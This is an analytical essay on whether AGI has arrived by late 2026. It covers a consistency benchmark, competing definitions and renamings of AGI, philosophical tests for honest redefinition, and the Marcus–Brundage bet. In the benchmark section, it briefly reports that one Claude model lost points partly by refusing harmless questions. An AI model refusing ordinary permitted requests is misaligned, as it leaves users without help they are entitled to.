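*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do easy things every time, whereas most tests measure whether a model can do something difficult at least once. One question shows a photograph of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

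The test has 544 questions in 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that use different names or a different layout. The researchers, who work at Google, ran 18 models on every question six times. From the results, they calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter measure. The difference was larger for weaker models. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try and 29.4 points behind when it had to be right 16 times, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions. A business whose software reads invoices correctly 97% of the time still needs someone to check all of them, unless the errors are predictable.

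The errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, are fairly predictable. It was right 97.8% of the time on a single try, and it answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries. It mostly fails the same few questions rather than making random mistakes. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

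These numbers probably overstate how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model from a panel, mostly released before the summer of 2026, had got it wrong. There is also no human score for the stricter measure. Four people answered each original question once, without a calculator or the internet, and were right 90.8% of the time on the questions that made it into the final test. The best models did better than this on a single try. If errors were independent, a person with 90.8% accuracy would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 21% of the time (0.908¹⁶). The true figure is surely higher, since people who understand a question tend to get it right again, but it is not necessarily 100%.

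People and models differ more clearly in which questions they get wrong. In the larger pool of original questions, people were most accurate on those about images and least accurate on those about mathematics, logic and language. For models the order was reversed. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to classify the models' wrong answers, and it attributed 73% of them to visual perception. Typically, the models misjudged where something was or which way it pointed, or miscounted overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. Many answers were off by only one.

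More reasoning does little to fix these errors, because a model that has misread a picture can keep reasoning from the same misreading. When the researchers reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell from 97.5% to 55.1% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% for vision.

Vision is improving, however, so poor vision may soon no longer support the weak version of the suspicion. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 73.9% on the vision families, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% in November. Anthropic's Fable rose from 30.5% in version 5.1 to 62.4% in version 5.2.

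### Nobody asked them to make coffee

Physical skill is the oldest unfulfilled prediction, going back to Minsky's machine that would grease a car, and the tests described so far cannot show how close AI is to it. Hendrycks and colleagues left out movement and touch to measure the mind rather than the quality of its "actuators or sensors". Humanity's Last Exam consists of questions about text and pictures, and the ARC games take place on a screen.

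Researchers do measure physical skills, but in systems other than GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society points to benchmarks for robots and to research by Waymo, the self-driving car company, that compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. If AGI has to be able to cook in a stranger's kitchen, as Marcus's bet with Musk required, a high score on computer tasks is not evidence of that ability. Physical skills don't matter if AGI means cognitive tasks only, as it does for Hendrycks and colleagues.

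### The case that AGI is already here

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who with Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI had arrived, suggested to Musser that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader ability. A language model trains on one task, as a chess program does, but predicting the next word of any text requires knowledge of whatever the text is about.

Musser objects that language is a separate faculty in humans, since people who lose it through brain damage can often still do mathematics, play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean division and can call on other software where they are weak. The results of Humanity's First Exam count somewhat against him. On the stricter measure, the nine best models scored between 83% and 97% on text and between 64% and 89% on questions with images, so mastery of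 language has evidently not yet brought equally reliable vision.

GPT-4 especially impressed researchers at the time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) cites a paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which showed the model solving new problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model 27 points out of 100. Both assessments can be accurate, because the "Sparks" paper described the range of problems GPT-4 could handle, while Hendrycks and colleagues' test battery measured how far it fell short of an educated adult on each ability.

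People who think AGI has already arrived say that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. They are partly right. Musser writes that after programs beat people at chess and Go, and again after the rise of chatbots, the field redrew the line between humans and machines to keep them distinct. Hendrycks and colleagues, who do not think AGI has arrived, also call AGI "a constantly moving goalpost". But moving a standard is sometimes reasonable. Before Deep Blue, it was reasonable to think that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue won without it, which showed that chess was a bad test. Musser adds that AI companies are now doing the opposite, trying to erase the distinction between humans and machines.

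The most prominent recent example is Jensen Huang's announcement, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that this was his second such announcement that year, and that he had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. If AGI had already arrived by then, Astra can't have brought it about, so it is hard to tell what standard he has in mind. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reports that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and had another 400,000 on the way. These numbers give an idea of how much Nvidia stands to gain from such enthusiasm.

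### Three objections and a checklist

Ben Goertzel told Musser that Astra, which he had been using, did only things he could do himself, but faster. He also thinks it lacks a creative spark. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude produced the Riemann proof, which no mathematician had managed in 167 years, so Goertzel's first complaint no longer applies to the best systems, even if it was fair to Astra in his own work. His second complaint is harder to assess, because some people will see creativity in the proof, others will credit Alpöge, and there is no agreed test to settle the question.

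Joscha Bach objects to how much text and computing power today's models need. He is right that they need a great deal, and better test scores would not resolve his objection, since a model can score 100% on any test and still have needed an enormous amount of text to train. But Bach also wants the system to reason and learn much better than people do, so his standard is well above human level.

Gary Marcus has done the most to make his objection testable. He and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus cited the list when he rejected Huang's announcement.

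The AGI Society included the list in a comparison published a week after Astra's release. The comparison sets Astra's results beside the tests that researchers have proposed over the years, from Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation, to the coffee test and DeepMind's levels. The society assumes that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. It could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain. Several other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence had not been tested on Astra.

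The available results are uneven. OpenAI reports that Astra, besides its near-perfect mathematics score, got 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 (which tests work through a computer's command line), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. By these figures, Astra is useful for many kinds of computer work but still fails a large share of the harder tasks. This fits neither Huang's announcement nor the idea that the technology has stopped improving.

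The society also warns against adding together the achievements of different systems. A company whose models can together do nearly everything does not necessarily have one model that can. In the same month, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* calls it only the second Millennium Prize Problem that anyone has solved. But an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra helped check it.

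ARC Prize says explicitly that nobody should take even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, according to the AGI Society. In January 2026, before the test launched, Chollet and colleagues had already written that AI still needed new ideas to reach AGI, such as a way to separate reasoning from knowledge, and that researchers would need new tests to tell when those ideas had arrived.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

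Better tests would resolve some of these disputes, but not the ones about what "AGI" should mean.

| Question | Fact or definition? | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI stall while leaders were changing their language? | Fact | Scores on the same test before and after, which show that it did not |
| Can a model keep what it learns from ordinary use? | Fact | Teach it something, start again a week later without notes, and ask |
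| Are models less consistent than people on easy questions? | Fact | Ask people the same families of questions 16 times |
| Can one system do all the things that a company's various models can do? | Fact | Run every test on the same model |
| Is a wide range of abilities enough, or must they all be strong? | Definition | Agreement on the weakest acceptable ability |
| Must AGI learn from as little experience as a person? | Definition | Agreement on whether the method of learning matters, or only the result |
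| Does AGI need physical skills? | Definition | Agreement on which tasks count |

Psychology offers only limited help in defining AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* observes that people arguing about AGI have largely ignored psychologists, who already have a definition of general intelligence. Psychologists infer it from the way people's scores on different mental tests rise together, and AI models show a similar pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra came top or joint top in all four categories of Humanity's First Exam, and the smallest models were near the bottom in most of them. But this pattern across models could hold even if every model were much better at algebra than at counting keys. People who ask whether one system is general are arguing about that unevenness.

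## How can an honest change of name be told from an evasive one?

After an honest change of name, people can still check what happened to the old promises. Astronomers made such a change in 2006, as Pinder (2018) recounts in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*. They had discovered Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, but could not say whether it was a tenth planet because "planet" had no accepted definition, so they wrote one that excluded both Eris and Pluto. People who had learned that there were nine planets could find out why there were now eight.

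Since the 1940s, philosophers have studied what is involved in replacing one term with another, and their work suggests five checks for the names people now use instead of "AGI". Dario Amodei's "powerful AI" does fairly well on them, and Mark Zuckerberg's "personal superintelligence" does badly.

### Replacing a vague word with an exact one

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, the first step is to settle which uses of the old word matter and what the new concept is for. Carnap then wanted the new concept to have four qualities, each a matter of degree:

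- It is similar enough to the old one to do the same job.
- It is more exact, with clear rules for using it.
- It is fruitful, meaning that it helps people state general laws or connects with theories that already work.
- It is as simple as the other three allow.

Carnap's example was replacing "warmer" with "temperature". Two people may disagree about which of two rooms feels warmer, but they can check which has the higher temperature with a thermometer. Temperature, unlike the feeling of warmth, also appears in the laws of physics. A new concept can even change the answer in cases that used to seem clear. Ordinary speakers had always counted whales as fish, but biologists stopped doing so because a narrower concept of fish was more useful in their research.

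A replacement for "AGI" can therefore exclude systems that some people used to call AGI and still be honest. Several replacements can also be good, since regulators and forecasters need the concept for different purposes. But a replacement has to be more exact than the original, and "personal superintelligence" isn't. Fruitfulness is a harder test for all the new names, because nobody has discovered laws of general intelligence in machines. The nearest equivalent to such a law would be a score that predicted how well a system would do at work it had not yet tried.

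### Has the speaker changed the subject?

The philosopher Peter Strawson objected in 1963 that explication does not solve the problems that puzzle people about everyday concepts. He wrote that using it for these problems is "to change the subject", and compared it to offering a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart.

Pinder thinks philosophers have reduced this objection to a slogan. On his reading, Strawson expected a solution to correct the reasoning that led to the puzzle and to explain why that reasoning had seemed convincing. If the same object feels warm to one person and cold to another, we may wonder whether it is really either. A thermometer reading does not answer that question. Carnap replied that some problems disappear when people use more exact language, because vague language created them.

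Both men have a point about AGI. "Is GPT-6 Astra AGI?" is largely the kind of question Carnap had in mind, since much of the disagreement goes away once everyone uses the same definition. But an investor who asks whether OpenAI has built what Sam Altman said in January 2025 it knew how to build is asking about the company's progress, not the meaning of a word. If the company answers that it is now aiming for superintelligence, it has changed the subject. It could adopt the new goal and still answer the question by listing the abilities it had meant and saying which now exist.

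Pinder also distinguishes between introducing a new concept and replacing the old one. Amazon did only the first when it spoke of "useful general intelligence" while its lab kept "AGI" in its name. Using both terms is not dishonest, but it lets a company choose whichever suits its audience.

### When to give up a word, and two mistakes about names

Some philosophers would rather abandon certain words than improve them. In *The Concept of Democracy*, Cappelen (2023) argues that "democracy" and "democratic" mean nothing. He argues both that the words are defective and that we can easily do better. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025) disputes his conclusion for political theorists.

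Critics have made a good case that "AGI" is a defective term, but whether we can easily do better depends on the purpose. Helen Toner's milestones are better for a government worried about unemployment. Nothing is better than "AGI", as Shane Legg meant it, for checking his 2011 forecast of AGI by 2028. A company can't use Cappelen's argument to justify replacing "AGI" with an undefined "superintelligence", because the new word has the same defect.

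In 1927 the psychologist Truman Kelley described the "jangle fallacy", which is to assume that two things are different because they have different names. He had in mind school tests of "intelligence" and "achievement", which he thought measured largely the same thing. New names for AGI can lead people into this mistake. The opposite mistake, the "jingle fallacy", is to assume that two things are the same because they share a name. People make it when they argue about AGI without noticing that they are using different definitions.

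One way to avoid the jangle fallacy is to look for a system that would fit one term but not the other. Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) is very close to Chollet's idea of intelligence, but a system that learned everything people can learn, and nothing more, might fit his idea and would not be SAI, so the difference is real, though small. President Trump's order uses the same definition for "Super Intelligence" as existing law uses for AI, so no system could fit only one of those terms.

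### Revisions that only protect a claim

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos asked when scientists may rescue a theory by revising it. He did not think they should abandon a theory at the first awkward fact, since every theory faces some. In the 19th century, for example, Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 observers found Neptune there. Lakatos called such changes progressive because they lead to new predictions that turn out to be right. If the astronomers had added that the planet was impossible to detect, they would only have protected Newton's theory from refutation.

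A definition is not a prediction, so Lakatos's distinction applies to the forecasts people make with it. Imagine a company that forecast AGI by 2025 and missed the date because its system could not form lasting memories. The company might say that AGI never required memory, which only protects the forecast. Or it might admit that memory was harder than it expected and say what its systems will do without lasting memory by the end of 2027. The second answer also changes the standard, but it gives critics a new chance to prove the company wrong.

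The same distinction applies to sceptics who raise the standard after a machine meets it. When they dropped chess as a test after Deep Blue's victory, they implied that a program could be a chess champion and still be useless at everything else, which was true of Deep Blue.

### A procedure for judging claims about AGI

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026), J. E. Aguilera Briones proposed a procedure for judging definitions of AGI. It starts from W. B. Gallie's idea of essentially contested concepts, words that praise as well as describe. Aguilera Briones claims only that "AGI" has several of the features Gallie listed. The paper leaves open whether it has another, a shared example that the rival sides recognise. The obvious candidate is the human mind, but Goldfeder and colleagues, who proposed SAI, deny that the human mind is general.

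The procedure has four steps:

1. Identify what the definition counts as an achievement, such as finishing tasks, replacing workers or learning quickly.
2. Rate the definition low, partial or high on five criteria. Could independent judges agree on whether a system meets it? Does it require a breadth of ability that nobody can adjust afterwards? Does it say whether the system must act on its own? Does it say whom or what to compare the system with? Does it keep the same meaning over time?
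3. Record who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who decides whether a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the decision, and who may revise the definition.
4. Report all of this without combining it into one score.

No definition got a high rating on all five criteria. Chollet's definition and the one by Hendrycks and colleagues did best, with three high ratings and two partial ones. OpenAI's charter got five partial ratings. The popular definition of AGI as whatever beats humans at most cognitive tasks got one partial rating and four low ones.

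An honest revision can still make progress harder to follow. Chollet revised his puzzles openly and explained why, but the second set was so much harder than the first that scores on the two are not comparable. His definition therefore lost marks for stability.

Aguilera Briones then applies the procedure to a typical claim, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as the standard, but they require a system to match that adult across all ten abilities, including memory. The claim requires only "many" tasks, which the person making it can choose, so it is much easier to satisfy than their definition, though it sounds as demanding. The systems in this example date from 2024 and 2025, so the verdict on them is out of date, but people can still use the phrase "well-educated adult"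 in both ways.

The procedure's main weakness is that one person designed it, chose the definitions, rated them and wrote the claim used as the example. Nobody has yet shown that a second person would give the same ratings. Aguilera Briones admits this and discloses a professional interest, since the paper's conclusion supports the author's wider research on how countries can control the technology they import. The criteria are meant for public verdicts on whether AGI has arrived, so a forecaster, or someone who wants an early warning of danger, might reasonably weigh them differently.

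### Five checks for a new name

The following checks combine these ideas:

1. **Is the new term easier to test?** Carnap wanted a replacement to be more exact than the original.
2. **Has the proposer explained how it relates to the old term?** Otherwise people may not notice a change of subject, or may mistake one thing for two.
3. **Does the proposer still judge old promises by their old wording?** A new definition can apply to new promises, but it cannot fulfil old ones.
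4. **Did the proposer fix the standard before the result?** If not, the standard may only protect a claim from refutation.
5. **Does the proposer gain from the change?** Most proposers do, and it does not make them wrong. It is a reason to want someone else to decide whether a system meets the standard.

| Check | SAI | Powerful AI | Personal superintelligence | US government's "Super Intelligence" |
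|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier to test? | Partly: speed of learning, but with no unit or list of tasks | Yes, for most of the listed abilities | No | Yes, but so broad that a spam filter passes |
| Relation to the old term explained? | Yes, in detail | Partly: Amodei says why he dislikes "AGI" but not which definition his list replaces | No | Yes: it means the same as "AI" |
| Old promises judged by old wording? | No known promises of AGI to judge | Yes: he kept his 2024 definition when he updated his forecast | No: the letter omits Meta's earlier goal of "full general intelligence" | Yes: existing laws and contracts keep their wording |
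| Standard fixed before the result? | Partly: someone still has to choose the important tasks | Yes, in October 2024 | No standard | Yes, but it is not a standard for advanced AI |
| Does the proposer gain? | Yes: LeCun's company does the research that SAI favours | Yes: Anthropic sells AI | Yes: Meta sells the glasses | Perhaps politically |

Meta's term does worst, because readers cannot tell from Zuckerberg's letter whether Meta reached its old goal, postponed it or gave it up.

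SAI has a different problem, which is that testers could pick the tasks a system learns quickly. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* rejects checklists of skills because the number of possible skills is unlimited, so testing them all would never end. That is a reasonable objection to testing everything, but testers still have to choose some tasks. Publishing a sample in advance would prevent selective picking without requiring a complete list.

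The government's term is a bad name even though it passes most of the checks. "Superintelligence" already meant something else, so the new use encourages the jingle fallacy. The term passes because it does not conceal a broken promise, and the checks are better at detecting evasion than confusion.

### Has "powerful AI" arrived?

In October 2024 Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. That year is almost over, and his list of its properties is specific enough to compare with what AI can do now.

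| What Amodei listed | Can outsiders judge it now? | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proves unsolved theorems | Yes | Met, though with an expert's guidance: in November 2026 Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic produced the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Writes extremely good novels | Only as a matter of opinion | No agreed standard |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Partly | Strong in mathematics, unclear in most other fields |
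| Uses a computer and the internet more skilfully than the most capable people | Yes | Probably not met: GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer |
| Works alone for hours, days or weeks | Yes | Met for hours on some tasks; weeks of varied work without help are harder to confirm |
| Controls robots and laboratory equipment through a computer | Yes, with access to the equipment | Unclear, since the best-known robot tests involve other systems |
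| Runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Speed, yes; the number of copies, only with the company's records | Unclear |
| Copies work separately or together | Yes | Met, but Amodei does not say how well they must cooperate |

Judging some of these abilities requires one more fact. For example, Astra took about 40 minutes per task in a test of operating ordinary software. That is ten times human speed only if a skilled person would need almost seven hours. Similarly, a company that ran a million copies on the 100,000 chips used to train Astra would need each chip to run ten copies at once, and only the company knows how many its chips can run.

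Whether a system can work alone is also hard to judge, because it can finish a job and still need constant attention. The economist Basil Halperin asked GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but only with him "babysitting it for three hours" (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). One person's experience with an older model is weak evidence about AI in general, but it shows why a test should record how much help a system gets as well as whether it finishes.

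On the public evidence, powerful AI has probably not arrived. AI falls short most clearly in using a computer better than the most capable people can. The table is also a lenient test, because it combines results from different systems, while Amodei describes a single model. But a company may have a better model that it has not released.

However, Amodei's forecast has not failed, because he said only that powerful AI *could* come in 2026, and no result this year could have refuted that. He defined powerful AI in advance but did not set a date by which he would admit to being wrong. The forecast would have been much easier to judge if he had given a probability for each year.

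### A bet with the rules written first

Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, did fix both a standard and a date. On 30 December 2024, Miles Brundage bet Gary Marcus that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If Brundage is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and if not, Brundage gives $20,000. Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as work for experts and four as at the limits of the most proficient people. They do not label each task, but the list seems to follow that order:

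- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and know when to laugh; answer questions about a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
- **The most proficient people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize; write screenplays worthy of an Oscar; make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize; translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

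A panel that both Marcus and Brundage accept will decide the result. Developers cannot divide the tasks among ten completely separate systems, but they may adapt a system to a task with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking, which Marcus had included in an earlier challenge, and explained that they did not want the result to depend on advances in hardware. In a good example of changing a standard openly, they later published a clarification of the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns. A system now has to translate all 20 proofs, using only mathematics that computer libraries already contain or that a limited amount of extra reading can supply.

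Forrester thinks some of the tasks on the list look more like superintelligence than human-level ability, and readers made the same complaint in the comments on Marcus and Brundage's post. The scoring supports them, because a system that did everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would score six and lose the bet. To reach eight, it must also do two of the four hardest tasks. The AGI Society says OpenAI used Astra to put its Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, so translating proofs may be one of the two. For the other, the system would still have to produce a prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery with little or no human involvement.

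Success on eight tasks would therefore be strong evidence of general ability, as Marcus and Brundage agreed, but failure would not show that a system falls short of an ordinary adult. Very few well-educated adults could write an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Roytburg overlooks this difference when he says the list makes the "well-educated adult" definition tangible. The list also predates that definition, which Hendrycks and colleagues published about ten months later.

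Another reader pointed out that the bet has no rule for how often a system must succeed. A system might produce one legal brief without an invented case by luck. The judges can ask for more, but the rules set a number only for the mathematics task.

Marcus is a co-author of the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Forrester accuses him of moving the goalposts by citing the harder list after Astra's release. Both standards were public long before Astra, so Marcus did not invent a new one. But he could choose between them after seeing the result, and anyone with several old standards can pick whichever gives the answer they prefer. Choosing the standard in advance would prevent this.

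In August 2025 the consultancy Forrester published its own standard for AGI, which it now says Astra meets. The first stage, "competent AGI", requires a system to work effectively within a specific domain under close supervision, which is an undemanding use of the word "general". Forrester also sells the report that contains the standard, and it was Forrester that decided Astra had met it.

In March 2026 Jensen Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a company worth $1 billion, but he did not mention this standard when he announced in September that AGI had arrived. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could build such a company only in theory until one person with an AI model, or an AI agent alone, has done it.
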